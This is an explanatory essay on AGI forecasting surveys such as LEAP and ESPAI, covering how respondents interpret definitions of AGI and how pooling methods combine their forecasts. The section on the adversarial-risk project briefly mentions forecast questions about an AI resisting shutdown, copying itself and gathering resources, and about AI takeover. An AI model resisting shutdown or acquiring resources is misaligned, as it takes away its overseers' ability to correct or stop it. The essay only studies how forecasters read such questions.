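In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. They also forecast the year, assuming that this happens. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must meet two conditions:

- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
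- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Under this definition, the median expert gave an 80% chance of a majority before 2100 and, if there is one, a 50% chance that it comes by 2050. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, again assuming a majority at some point, so a panelist who shares their median views gives a majority by then only a 20% chance (0.8 × 0.25).

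A footnote to the same post describes the milestone differently, as the first year in which a commercial system beats the best humans at the great majority of non-physical work. This is a much higher standard than the 90th percentile. LEAP's background data for another question lists 747,750 lawyers working in the United States in 2024, so an AI lawyer at the 90th percentile would still be worse than about 75,000 of them.

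In other ways the footnote is easier to satisfy. It sets no limit on cost, and an AI could meet it by handling the vast majority of all office tasks while failing in a few occupations, which would not satisfy the main text. The post presents both as the institute's definition and doesn't reconcile them. The main text is more detailed and probably closer to what panelists saw, and the footnote is probably a loose summary. A journalist who quotes the footnote next to "2050" would be attaching that date to a different event from the one the main text describes.

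Even the detailed version leaves much to the panelists' judgment. Nobody is likely to test an AI on nine-tenths of the tasks in every office job and compare its performance on each with that of a 2025 professional, so panelists will have to generalise from benchmarks, news and their own use of the product. They can vote without any tests, whereas it is unclear whether anyone will run the tests that the two Metaculus questions require.

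### A vote share or a probability?

LEAP's first wave used the same approach for a much nearer date, in the question about slow, moderate and rapid progress that the institute at first misreported. Panelists read more than two pages describing the three scenarios, then forecast "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for AI's capabilities. The average expert forecast 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid, leaving 49% for moderate.

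The first version of the report, released on 10 November 2025, presented this as "a 23% chance of the world most closely mirroring" the rapid scenario. Bouchard objected that a share of votes is not a probability. For example, a poll-based model that predicts a candidate will win 55% of the vote may give that candidate a 90% chance of victory.

Two panelists can both answer 23% but disagree about whether the panel might vote overwhelmingly for "rapid". One is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" in 2030, perhaps because AI will be very good at software but bad at housework, and a minority will care more about the software. The other thinks there's a 23% chance of a breakthrough so obvious that everyone will choose "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody will.

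Suppose that a panelist gives rapid progress, as they understand it, a probability *p*. They expect a share *a* of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and a share *b* to choose it if it doesn't. The share they expect on average is

*E* = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

This equals *p* when the panel is sure to be unanimous and right, so that *a* is 100% and *b* is zero. Otherwise an answer of 23% can go with quite different beliefs:

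| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid (*a*) | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't (*b*) | Probability of rapid progress implied by an answer of 23% (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |
| 80% | 10% | 19% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |

The calculation also assumes that panelists reported an average. If the organisers score answers by squared error, the average is the best answer. If they score by absolute error, the best answer is the median, which is zero for the panelist expecting all or nothing. Bouchard makes a similar point with an Icelandic volcano. Panelists are asked what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that it has erupted since the question was asked. Someone who thinks an eruption is slightly more likely than not could reasonably answer 51%, as an average, or 100%, as the most likely result.

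Connacher Murphy, replying in a personal capacity, quickly agreed that the report should have said "best matching" when describing the scenarios. But he defended the use of probabilities, arguing that the panel's collective judgement can stand in for the truth and that asking about a future vote let the institute reward accuracy. This defence works to the extent that the panel's members agree with each other. They probably won't, since people already disagreed in 2025 about whether AI had reached the slow scenario.

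Bouchard raised the problem with vote shares on 20 November and credits titotal with persuading the institute. By 2 December the institute had corrected the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

The correction makes the report match the question, but it can't show how panelists understood the question when they answered. One participating forecaster admitted misreading it as asking for the chance that a scenario would win the most votes. On that reading, someone certain that the votes would split 28–49–23 should have answered 0% for "rapid", because "moderate" would be sure to win.

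### How slow was "slow progress"?

Bouchard's complaint that the slowest scenario was too ambitious went beyond software. In that scenario, by the end of 2030, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. AI can write a three-minute song that listeners rate as highly as a major record label's, and can resolve most customer service complaints. Bouchard called this "either nearly AGI or AGI outright".

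That goes too far, because in the same scenario robots are slower than most people and sometimes need help, AI-written novels need heavy rewriting by humans, and scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from laboratories run by people. AI matches a competent assistant only on well-defined tasks of up to an hour. Such a system would fall well short of the definition LEAP later used for AGI.

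But the institute's summary erred in the other direction. The first version of the report said that in the slow scenario "progress will plateau at close-to-current levels, with few improvements in capabilities". This description gave no hint that the scenario included robots doing the dishes. Around the time of the dispute, Metaculus forecasters did not expect such robots until mid-2032, although Bouchard grants that the comparison depends on how one reads the scenario. The 28% for slow progress was therefore misleading, because it was neither a probability nor a forecast of stagnation.

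Parts of the scenario have dated quickly, including its software standard of completing about half of all eight-hour freelance jobs. In May 2026, METR added a model to its benchmark that could complete tasks of just over three hours with 80% success. Benchmark tasks are tidier than freelance jobs, but the scenario's standard no longer looks demanding for 2030.

It is harder to say whether the demanding floor distorted the answers. Panelists had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered futures in which AI hardly improves. Bouchard worries that the three options anchor panelists by suggesting which futures a sensible person would consider. In the comments on Bouchard's post, Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, replied that panelists evidently didn't find the slow scenario very ambitious, or they would have given it more than 28%. Bouchard answered that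 the results aren't evidence if either a low or a high number could be used to prove there is no bias.

Tereick's argument has some merit. If most experts had shared Bouchard's view of the slow scenario, only a very strong anchor could have brought their average down to 28%. But a milder effect could easily have moved ten or twenty points from "slow" to "moderate", because people who are unsure tend to choose the middle of three options. A fourth option, in which AI in 2030 is much like AI in 2025, would have separated the people who expected stagnation from those who expected slow but useful progress. Murphy kept to three on the grounds that more scenarios would make the survey longer and the answers less careful.

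### Forecasting the voters

Forecasting a future vote means predicting both what AI will be able to do and how the voters will judge it. If the five members of a panel would first agree that AGI exists in 2031, 2036, 2048, 2060 and 2075 respectively, the third vote would create a majority in 2048. Everyone on the panel should therefore forecast 2048, including the member who will consider the matter settled in 2031.

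The advantage is that Ana and Ben, who gave different dates for AGI only because they read the word differently, would now be forecasting the same event. Each can set aside their own reading and predict what the middle of the panel will say. But that requires knowing what their colleagues think, which people often judge poorly. If Ana assumes that most panelists share her reading and Ben assumes that they share his, they will still answer 2032 and 2045.

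Even a carefully worded definition leaves voters some discretion. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger describes a project with 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical. Both groups put the chance of "powerful AI" by 2100 at about 90%, under a definition that required AI to exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains. The worried group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Karger suspects that the two groups may have had different ideas of how far AI would have advanced by the time it met the definition. If they had to vote on whether a particular system met it, they might disagree.

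The result also depends on who votes. LEAP's experts are 40% computer scientists, 10% economists, 15% people from industry and 35% policy specialists. Suppose that 45% of the computer scientists, 20% of the economists, 80% of the industry members and 50% of the policy specialists think AGI exists. The total is

0.40 × 45 + 0.10 × 20 + 0.15 × 80 + 0.35 × 50 = 49.5%,

so officially AGI doesn't exist. If the panel had five percentage points more people from industry and five fewer computer scientists, the total would be 51.25% and AGI would have arrived.

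To partly guard against this, the institute will recruit another panel with the original proportions if the current one disbands or its make-up changes significantly before the 2030 vote on the three scenarios. The professions also differed little in their forecasts in the first three waves, so the mix may matter less than in this example. But fixed proportions can't control which computer scientists stay. Those who lost interest because AI disappointed them may be the first to leave, and the rest would be more inclined to judge that AGI has arrived.

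The present panel offers little guidance on how a panel would vote in 2090, because most of those voters haven't been born yet. They will have grown up with AI systems that today's experts can hardly imagine, and may consider the performance of professionals in 2025 an outdated benchmark. An expert who gives an 80% chance of a majority before 2100 is forecasting those voters' standards as well as the technology.

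Panelists who vote also have a stake in the result, because it determines whether their own forecasts were right. One vote among hundreds makes little difference to a prize, but people who have publicly predicted AGI may be quicker to conclude that it has arrived. For the 2030 vote, the institute plans to use a scoring method that rewards truthful answers, though this can't prevent panelists' expectations from biasing their sincere judgments.

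Relying on a panel's opinion causes fewer problems when the panel only has to decide a narrow point. One LEAP question is about whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute must first report a solution. If humans found it with AI's help, five specialists in the field vote on whether the AI's contribution was original and important, and whether the solution is unlikely to have been possible without it. They could still disagree about what counts as "important", but they would be judging a particular proof they can all read.

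## How can a survey find out what its respondents meant?

Most survey respondents answer alone and give only a number. ESPAI takes about 15 minutes to complete, and nobody asks respondents afterwards what they took "every task" to mean. Organisers can recover some of this information through methods that range from a few hours of interviews to two months of paid debate.

### Listening to people answer

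The easiest method is to watch a few people take the survey before it goes out. Grace and colleagues developed the 2016 questions through interviews with machine-learning researchers. AI Impacts also asks test respondents to think aloud, saying what they believe each question means and how they arrive at an answer. If a tester reads the definition of HLMI and says "so, when a robot can do my job", the team knows that the tester has overlooked the word "every" and can rewrite the question.

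Think-aloud tests can reveal misreadings that the organisers would not have anticipated. They can't show how common a misreading is, because there are too few testers, and someone explaining their answers to an interviewer probably reads more carefully than someone hurrying to finish. ESPAI's testing did not prevent the 69-year gap between its HLMI and FAOL forecasts. A tester who sees only one of those questions cannot notice that the two conflict. The tests also go out of date, since people who explained "human-level AI" aloud in 2016 had never used ChatGPT.

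Counting how many people skip a question doesn't help much, because people who misread a question usually don't realize it and answer anyway. In 2023, on average, 96% of those who saw an ESPAI question answered it. Even the most-skipped question, about the number of years until machines could replace AI researchers, was answered by 90%.

### Reading their reasons

A survey can ask respondents to explain their answers in writing, which gives evidence from the respondents themselves instead of a few testers. LEAP collects these explanations along with its forecasts, and they show that some panelists count nearly any future catastrophe as AI-related while others don't.

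Respondents' written reasons can reveal what they assumed when they answered. In a pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times faster before 2029. They measured progress by "effective compute", which is based on how much more computing power older methods would have needed to match a newer model. Progress counted as three times faster if effective compute grew as much in two years as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. This definition doesn't mention AGI, but the written reasons showed that experts generally took such a speed-up to imply AGI, while superforecasters were split.

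It is still hard to tell whether an answer reflects how an expert read the definition or what the expert believes about AI. An expert might have treated "three times faster" as another name for AGI, or might have understood the definition and thought that only AGI could cause such a speed-up.

People also tend to leave out their definitions, which are what the organisers most want to know. Someone who thinks a word has only one meaning sees no reason to explain it. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to break down arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. Speakers stated about 91% of their factual premises outright, but left about 40% of their definitions for the listener to infer.

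### Asking which systems count

Anchoring vignettes measure each respondent's standard directly. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues introduced the method in 2004 to compare answers from different countries. In their best-known example, people in China rated their say in government higher than people in Mexico did, although Mexicans had recently voted a long-ruling party out of office. Respondents in both countries also read the same vignettes, which were short descriptions of fictional people with more or less political influence, and rated how much say each person had. The Chinese respondents had a much lower standard for having a say, and adjusting for this reversed the ranking.

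A survey on AGI could ask for a date as usual and then describe three systems:

- System 1 does most office tasks that take a person up to a day, but somebody has to check its work.
- System 2 does every desk job without supervision, but no physical work.
- System 3 does every job, including repairing boilers and nursing patients.

Respondents say whether they would call each one AGI. Suppose Ana gives 2032 and Ben gives 2045, as before, and a third respondent, Farah, gives 2040.

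| Respondent | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | Date for AGI | What this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | not AGI | AGI | AGI | 2032 | System 1 by 2032; System 2 in 2032 or later |
| Ben | not AGI | not AGI | AGI | 2045 | System 2 by 2045; System 3 in 2045 or later |
| Farah | AGI | AGI | AGI | 2040 | System 1 in 2040 or later |

System 1 falls short of Ana's standard for AGI and System 2 meets it, so she must expect System 1 no later than AGI and System 2 no earlier. The same reasoning gives the other rows.

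Ana's and Ben's dates are the furthest apart, but both answers fit a single forecast, with System 2 in 2032 and System 3 in 2045. Ana and Farah do disagree, because Ana expects System 1 by 2032 and Farah doesn't expect it before 2040.

The method rests on two assumptions. Response consistency means that people judge the descriptions by the same standard they used in their own answer. Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands each description the same way, and that the systems differ along a single scale.

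Both could fail for AI. Farah might have based her date for AGI on a vague idea of human-level AI, as many respondents seem to do, and only worked out a standard when she saw the three systems. AI's abilities are also too uneven to fit neatly on one scale. The descriptions don't say how much material each system needs to learn from, so someone who cares about that, as Joscha Bach does, couldn't classify any of the three. A few respondents might even call System 1 AGI but not System 3, and the organisers could at least tell from those answers that something had gone wrong.

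The descriptions should come after the request for a date, since they could otherwise change the forecast they are meant to explain.

No AI survey appears to have used the full method. Krafft, Young and colleagues came close in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019). They showed 98 AI researchers pictures and descriptions of six technologies, including licence-plate readers, the Roomba vacuum cleaner, Apple's Siri and a pair of binoculars, and asked how strongly they agreed that each was based on AI. The researchers then rated how relevant concerns such as an existential threat were to AI research. The team could have used the first ratings to interpret the second, but it was mainly interested in how researchers define AI.

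Other surveys have tried to give all respondents the same standard instead of measuring how their standards differ. *Particip-AI* (2024) attached an example to each point on its scales, so that "very beneficial" meant comparable to saving a life, and harms ran from jaywalking to terrorism. Field gave all respondents one definition of AGI because he wanted a concrete benchmark. A shared standard probably makes people's readings more alike, but it leaves no record of the differences that remain.

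### Describing a scenario and asking what follows

Organisers can also avoid the disputed word by describing a situation, asking how likely it is, and then asking what would follow if it happened.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used three scenarios for 2030 much like LEAP's. It surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Respondents forecast economic growth, productivity, labour-force participation and wealth inequality for 2030 and 2050, both overall and assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. They also gave the probability of each scenario. The instructions explained that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people used it. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a human.

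A single overall forecast combines beliefs about AI's abilities with beliefs about their consequences. If there were only two scenarios, rapid progress with probability *p* and everything else, a consistent forecast of growth would be

*G* = *p* × (growth if progress is rapid) + (1 − *p*) × (growth otherwise).

An economist who gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects growth of 6% a year if it happens and 2% if it doesn't, forecasts 2.8% overall (0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2). A colleague who gives it a 40% chance but expects growth of only 4% in that case also forecasts 2.8% (0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 2). The overall forecasts alone would not show that the first economist has more doubts about the technology and the second about its effects.

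Karger and colleagues separated experts' beliefs about the pace of AI progress from their beliefs about its economic effects. They found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to it, and less because they disagreed about the pace of progress. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress. If progress is rapid, economists expect growth of 3.5% a year by 2050 and a fall in labour-force participation from 62% to 55%, but they were much less certain about this scenario than about the economy overall. If experts all agreed on a date for AGI, most of their disagreement about the economy would therefore probably remain.

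The separation depends on how precisely the scenario is described. AI that surpasses humans "in most cognitive and physical tasks" might be slightly better than a typical worker or far better than any worker ever. Respondents who pictured the stronger system would presumably forecast more growth, and the difference would appear in the analysis as a disagreement about economics.

METR's pilot study ran into the same difficulty. At first, the median expert gave the threefold speed-up a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When they assumed that AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the figures were 20.5% and 18%, so most of that disagreement disappeared. But their forecasts of extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID or global energy use doubling or halving in a year, stayed far apart even when they assumed a tenfold speed-up. The experts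 generally associated a speed-up with AGI, but only some superforecasters did, so the two groups may have been forecasting the consequences of different things. The study had just 18 participants, so the exact figures don't mean much.

A few extra questions would help. After a conditional forecast, organisers could ask whether the respondent was imagining an AI that could, say, run a company without human help.

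### Bringing the two sides together

The most expensive method is to pay people who disagree to question each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the Forecasting Research Institute project in which 11 sceptics debated 11 people concerned about AI risk. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well.

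The project lasted eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum and had a video call with someone from the other side every two weeks. On these calls, they summarised each other's views and looked for questions whose answers, mostly due by 2030, might change their minds.

Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three credited the growing political response to AI. One had shifted some probability towards an AI takeover, which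 the definition doesn't cover unless it leads to extinction or collapse.

Such small changes in belief are not unusual. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

The two sides came closer when the organisers asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI and extended the period to 1,000 years. The broader set also included the loss of half the population and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale.

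| Event caused by AI | Sceptics | Concerned | Difference in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (final forecasts) | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 | 167 |
| Death of over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 31 | 32 |
| Any of the broader set of bad outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 27.4 | 4.6 |
| Any of the broader set within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |

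Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that disagreement shrank with both changes. In ratios it did, but the gap in percentage points was larger for the broader outcomes by 2100 than for existential catastrophe. Only the longer period brought the groups close on both measures. The concerned group expected nearly all the danger before 2100, with a median of 3% for the following century and 1% for the rest of the period. The sceptics' medians for those two periods were 12% and 20%. (Their three medians add up to nearly 40%, not 30%, because medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole.)

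### How much of the disagreement was verbal?

Different understandings of "existential catastrophe" can explain little of the gap between the two groups, because both had the same detailed definition and two months to discuss it. They could also summarise each other's arguments well. Much of their disagreement was about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

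The labels are more misleading. One of the sceptics wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another objected to the implication that only the other group was concerned. The median sceptic gives a 30% chance of something terrible within 1,000 years, which a reader would hardly guess from the label "sceptical of AI risk".

Karger suspected that the groups had different systems in mind when they forecast "powerful AI", and this is harder to rule out. Some sceptics argued that AI could pass the definition's 95% threshold and still leave important tasks to humans, and that robots would lag behind. They may have been picturing a weaker system, or expecting the same system to have less effect. The sceptics also gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI without using it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%. That looks like a real disagreement about how society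 would react.

The conditional questions left more room for different readings. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example "Will an AI resist being shut down?" People who expect dangerous AI may imagine it defying a powerful government, while others may imagine something harmless that only technically counts. The two groups would then react differently to a "yes", even if they would react the same way to the same actual event. When the project asked whether AI would be found able to copy itself, gather resources and avoid being switched off, one sceptic pointed out that the answer might be "Yes, but only barely".

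Participants also disagreed about what the world economy growing more than 15% in a year would imply for the risk of catastrophe. Ten thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower the risk, and four saw no effect. One concerned participant took the condition to mean that humanity had already survived a year with AGI, which would be good news. Others saw such growth as a sign that dangerous AI was on its way.

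Even the word "if" is ambiguous. Suppose respondents are asked how likely a catastrophe would be if the United States regulated AI. A law might make AI safer, but Congress might also have passed it because AI had become frightening, so someone could give a higher risk without thinking the law harmful. Rosenberg and colleagues judged from participants' written reasons that most had considered everything the event would reveal about the world, as well as its direct effects.

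The podcast study also suggests that most disagreement about existential risk is about the world rather than definitions. Koçak and colleagues used language models to compare 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about it from different speakers, and classified the conclusions as contradictory in 82% of the pairs. In the debate about AI and human relationships, the figure was only 26%, so in most pairs both speakers could have been right. Arguments about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and views of cause and effect, while definitions, such as what counts as genuine human connection, played a larger part in arguments about relationships.

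This may underestimate the role of definitions, because speakers often leave them unstated. If Ana had told the podcast that AGI would arrive in 2032 and Ben had said 2045, the models could easily have recorded a disagreement about the future, even if the two only meant different things by "AGI".

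## How can answers given under different definitions be combined?

Pooling, or combining many people's answers into one, works well when the answers differ because of errors. If ten people guess the height of a tower, those who guess too high partly cancel out those who guess too low. But their average is not useful if five of them were thinking of a different tower. Forecasts of AGI differ both because forecasters make errors and because they define AGI differently, and the usual pooling methods treat these differences alike.

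### From three points to a date

The ESPAI team first cleans each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities. In 2023, according to Grace and colleagues, it discarded 555 sets of answers in which the probability fell as the years increased, dropped 568 incomplete sets, and changed answers such as "2033" to 10 years.

The team discarded another 117 sets of answers because their probabilities added up to 100%. Someone who enters 20%, 30% and 50% for the next 10, 20 and 50 years may have divided 100% among three periods, when the question asks for running totals of 20%, 50% and 100%. But 20%, 30% and 50% could also be genuine running totals, so the team discarded such answers only from people who had given falling probabilities in answer to another question. The results probably still include a few people who misread the question this way.

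The team then fits a curve to each person's three points. It uses a gamma distribution, in which the probability that the event has happened within *t* years is

*F*(*t*) = ∫₀ᵗ *x*^(*k*−1) *e*^(−*x*/*θ*) d*x* / [Γ(*k*) *θ*^*k*].

The number *k* sets the shape of the curve, *θ* stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. A computer looks for the *k* and *θ* that bring the curve closest to the three points, by minimising the sum of the squared gaps,

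[*p*₁ − *F*(*t*₁)]² + [*p*₂ − *F*(*t*₂)]² + [*p*₃ − *F*(*t*₃)]².

A respondent might give HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. These were the median answers in 2023 among people asked to give a number of years for each probability. A curve with *k* = 1.5 and *θ* = 17 years fits these answers well, giving 10%, 50% and 88% at the same points.

Finally, the team averages the respondents' curves and finds the year the average reaches 50%. If three respondents' curves are at 90%, 50% and 10% in 2047, the average is 50% and the headline date is 2047. The date would be the same if all three were at 50%, so the date alone doesn't show whether the respondents agree.

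### What changed in the re-analysis

Adamczewski re-analyzed the 2023 data and changed several of these steps. He pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers, used curves that pass exactly through each person's three points, and took the median of the curves instead of the mean. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announces his report and isn't a second re-analysis. AI Impacts plans to use his code for future waves.

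| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His reconstruction of the original method puts FAOL at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

Replacing the gamma curve, or the measure of how well it fit, hardly changed the combined result, perhaps because most of the fits were acceptable. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% were extremely poor, though. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through two points exactly but usually not three. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which raises the odds 777-fold. Adamczewski blames the measure of fit, which squares the gaps between the curve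 and the answers, and so treats a miss of five percentage points near 99% as no worse than the same miss near 50%. Grace and colleagues also found that their results did not depend on the exact number of years they substituted for "never".

Using the median instead of the mean matters much more, especially for late dates. If a fifth of respondents give FAOL almost no chance for centuries, the mean can't reach 80% in that time, however sure everyone else is. The median reaches 80% as soon as half of the respondents give at least 80%. Partly for this reason, Adamczewski's combined forecast rises from 20% to 80% over 55 years, compared with 79 years for HLMI alone under the original method. The combined forecast looks more certain, although it draws on a wider range of opinion.

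Adamczewski deals with this by also publishing the range of answers. The middle half of respondents gave automation by 2048 a probability between 1% and 60%, and automation by 2103 a probability between 25% and 100%. He is very confident that showing this range is an improvement, but has very low confidence in his choice of the median and considers the mean reasonable too.

Merging the two questions also has a large effect, and it is the one choice that depends on what the respondents meant. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question as the FAOL question, so Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers to give the questions equal weight, though nothing in the data shows that equal weights are correct. Without resampling, HLMI answers would have made up 69% of the pool and the date would have been earlier.

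He defends the merger by arguing that "every task" and "every occupation" should describe the same event, so any difference between the answers is a framing effect. The ESPAI team already averages over one framing effect when it combines answers from people asked for years with answers from people asked for probabilities. He also argues that publishing two dates lets people choose the one they like. Of the seven papers he found that cited either date, six gave only the HLMI date.

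The argument is sound for the two question formats, because respondents are forecasting HLMI whether they are asked for a year or a probability. For HLMI and FAOL, it is sound only if respondents understood the two definitions as the same event. If they had different events in mind, 2073 isn't a forecast of either one and only summarises how researchers answer these questions.

### Six answers to two questions

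Suppose a survey asks six people how likely AGI is by 2040 and doesn't define the term. Three take it to mean AI that can do all desk work, and answer 80%, 70% and 60%. The other three think AGI must also be able to do all physical work, and answer 30%, 20% and 10%. The average of all six answers is 45%.

The three people who were thinking of desk work gave it a 70% chance on average, and the three who included physical work gave that a 20% chance. Averaging all six answers gives 45%, but nobody gave an answer close to that, and it isn't the group's forecast for either event. The combined average also depends on how many people use each definition. In a large sample with the same views, it would be 60% if four in five people thought of desk work.

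### Would another pooling rule help?

The mean of the probabilities is only one way to pool them. The median is another. A third is the geometric mean of odds, which converts each probability *p* into odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the odds together, takes the *n*th root for *n* people, and converts the result back into a probability:

pooled odds = [*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂/(1 − *p*₂) × … × *p*ₙ/(1 − *p*ₙ)]^(1/*n*).

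The geometric mean of odds responds more strongly to extreme answers than the ordinary mean does. In Adamczewski's example, two people give 1% and 10%, and then the lower answer drops to 0.1%. The ordinary mean falls only from 5.5% to about 5%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. This sensitivity is useful if the person who said 0.1% has good reasons for being so sure, but harmful if they are overconfident.

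For the six people above, the mean and the median are both 45%, and the geometric mean of odds is 43%. None of these figures is a forecast for desk work or for all work.

The rules do give different results when only a few people have an unusual reading. Say that five respondents take "AGI" to mean desk work and give it 50%, while a sixth includes physical work and gives it 0.1%. The median is 50%, the mean is 42% and the geometric mean of odds is 24%. The sixth answer doesn't change the median, which is appropriate for a survey about desk work. It pulls the geometric mean down sharply, as if a stricter reading were strong evidence against progress on desk work. But the median helps little when the readings are almost evenly split, as they were with Ana and Ben.

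The geometric mean of odds also fails when anyone answers 0% or 100%, as many ESPAI respondents did. A single 0% makes the pooled probability zero, or undefined if someone else answered 100%. Adamczewski tried replacing extreme answers with milder ones, but the result depended heavily on the cutoffs he chose. To get roughly the same curve as the ordinary mean, he had to raise every probability below about 10% and lower every one above about 90%. That adjustment would be odd because the survey asks half its respondents when the chance will reach 10% and 90%.

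Averaging the years is worse than averaging the probabilities. In 2023, the mean number of years until a 50% chance of FAOL was 784,000. About 390 people answered in that format, so three answers of "never" would be enough to produce such a figure.

### Averages of other people's forecasts

Some public dashboards average AGI forecasts from several websites and display a single date. This adds another layer of pooling, usually across different definitions.

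Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, published a more careful average of this kind in 2023. Its staff weighted five forecasts by how much they trusted each one, then combined them using the geometric mean of odds. One forecast came from Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong track records, and two came from individual researchers who study AI timelines.

| Forecast | Event | Median date | Weight |
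|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2022 | machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2059 | 8% |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | one system passes four tests, including building a model car | 2039 | 23% |
| Samotsvety | AI passes as human against a very capable person with expert help | 2043 | 40% |
| Ajeya Cotra | AI transforms the economy | 2040 | 17% |
| Holden Karnofsky | AI transforms the economy | 2060 | 12% |
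| Combined | – | 2045 | – |

The choice of pooling rule made little difference to Epoch AI's combined forecast, which gives 25% by 2030, 57% by 2050 and 88% by 2100. An ordinary weighted average of the same figures gives about 24%, 57% and 85%. But no pooling rule can determine which event the combined forecast refers to. Epoch AI warns that its sources forecast slightly different things. An AI could pass as human without transforming the economy, or transform the economy without being able to build a model car.

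The pooling method matters more for Epoch AI's other combined forecast, which pools five mathematical models with medians ranging from 2052 to after 3000. An ordinary weighted average gives a median of 2089, but Epoch AI says the result is sensitive to the weights and even more to the pooling method.

A dashboard that updates automatically can also move its forecast later because AI has progressed. In October 2026, Metaculus's medians were September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for general AI, so a dashboard that averaged only these two would show April 2029. If Metaculus then decided that weakly general AI had arrived, and the dashboard dropped the settled question, its date would jump 19 months to November 2030.

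Dashboards are more useful for following trends. If the questions and their weights stay the same, the differences between definitions mostly cancel out when readers compare one month's average with the next. If the average date moves two years earlier, that suggests forecasters expect faster progress than before, even though the date itself has no clear meaning. This still depends on forecasters reading the questions as they did before. Many of the same people may also be forecasting on several sites, so agreement between sites is weaker evidence than it looks.

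### Keeping the groups apart

The simplest alternative is to report the answers for each definition separately. A survey of the six people could report 70% for desk work and 20% for all work, with three respondents each. This requires knowing which definition each person used, so researchers must either define the term in the survey or ask respondents which example systems they would count.

80,000 Hours does something similar for published forecasts. Its table lists five groups, from company leaders to superforecasters, with the date by which each gives a 25% chance of AGI, a note on the definition, and the group's strengths and weaknesses. The company leaders' date comes with the comment "Unclear definition".

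Even this table needs checking. It describes the XPT's superforecasters and Samotsvety as using the same definition as Metaculus, but Hadshar found that the XPT's test contained only some of Metaculus's criteria, and Epoch AI describes Samotsvety's question as a demanding Turing test. The article also defines HLMI as AI that does every task better "or" more cheaply than humans, whereas the survey's definition uses "and". A machine that did every task more cheaply but worse than humans would therefore meet the article's definition but not the survey's.

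Reporting the answers separately also leaves readers to combine them. The article gives some weight to all five groups and concludes that experts consider AGI before 2030 a realistic possibility. That conclusion is vague enough to hold despite the differences in definition, but a precise date would not hold.

### What follows from logic alone

Some definitions are nested, so that AI can't meet the stricter one without meeting the looser one. AI that can do all work can, for example, do all desk work. In that case, for any consistent person and any date,

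P(loose) ≥ P(strict).

This means that in the six-person example, the group's average is at least 45% for desk work and at most 45% for all work. The three people who included physical work must think desk work at least as likely as all work, so their answers for desk work can't be lower than the 30%, 20% and 10% they gave. By the same reasoning, the three who were thinking of desk work can't give all work more than 80%, 70% and 60%.

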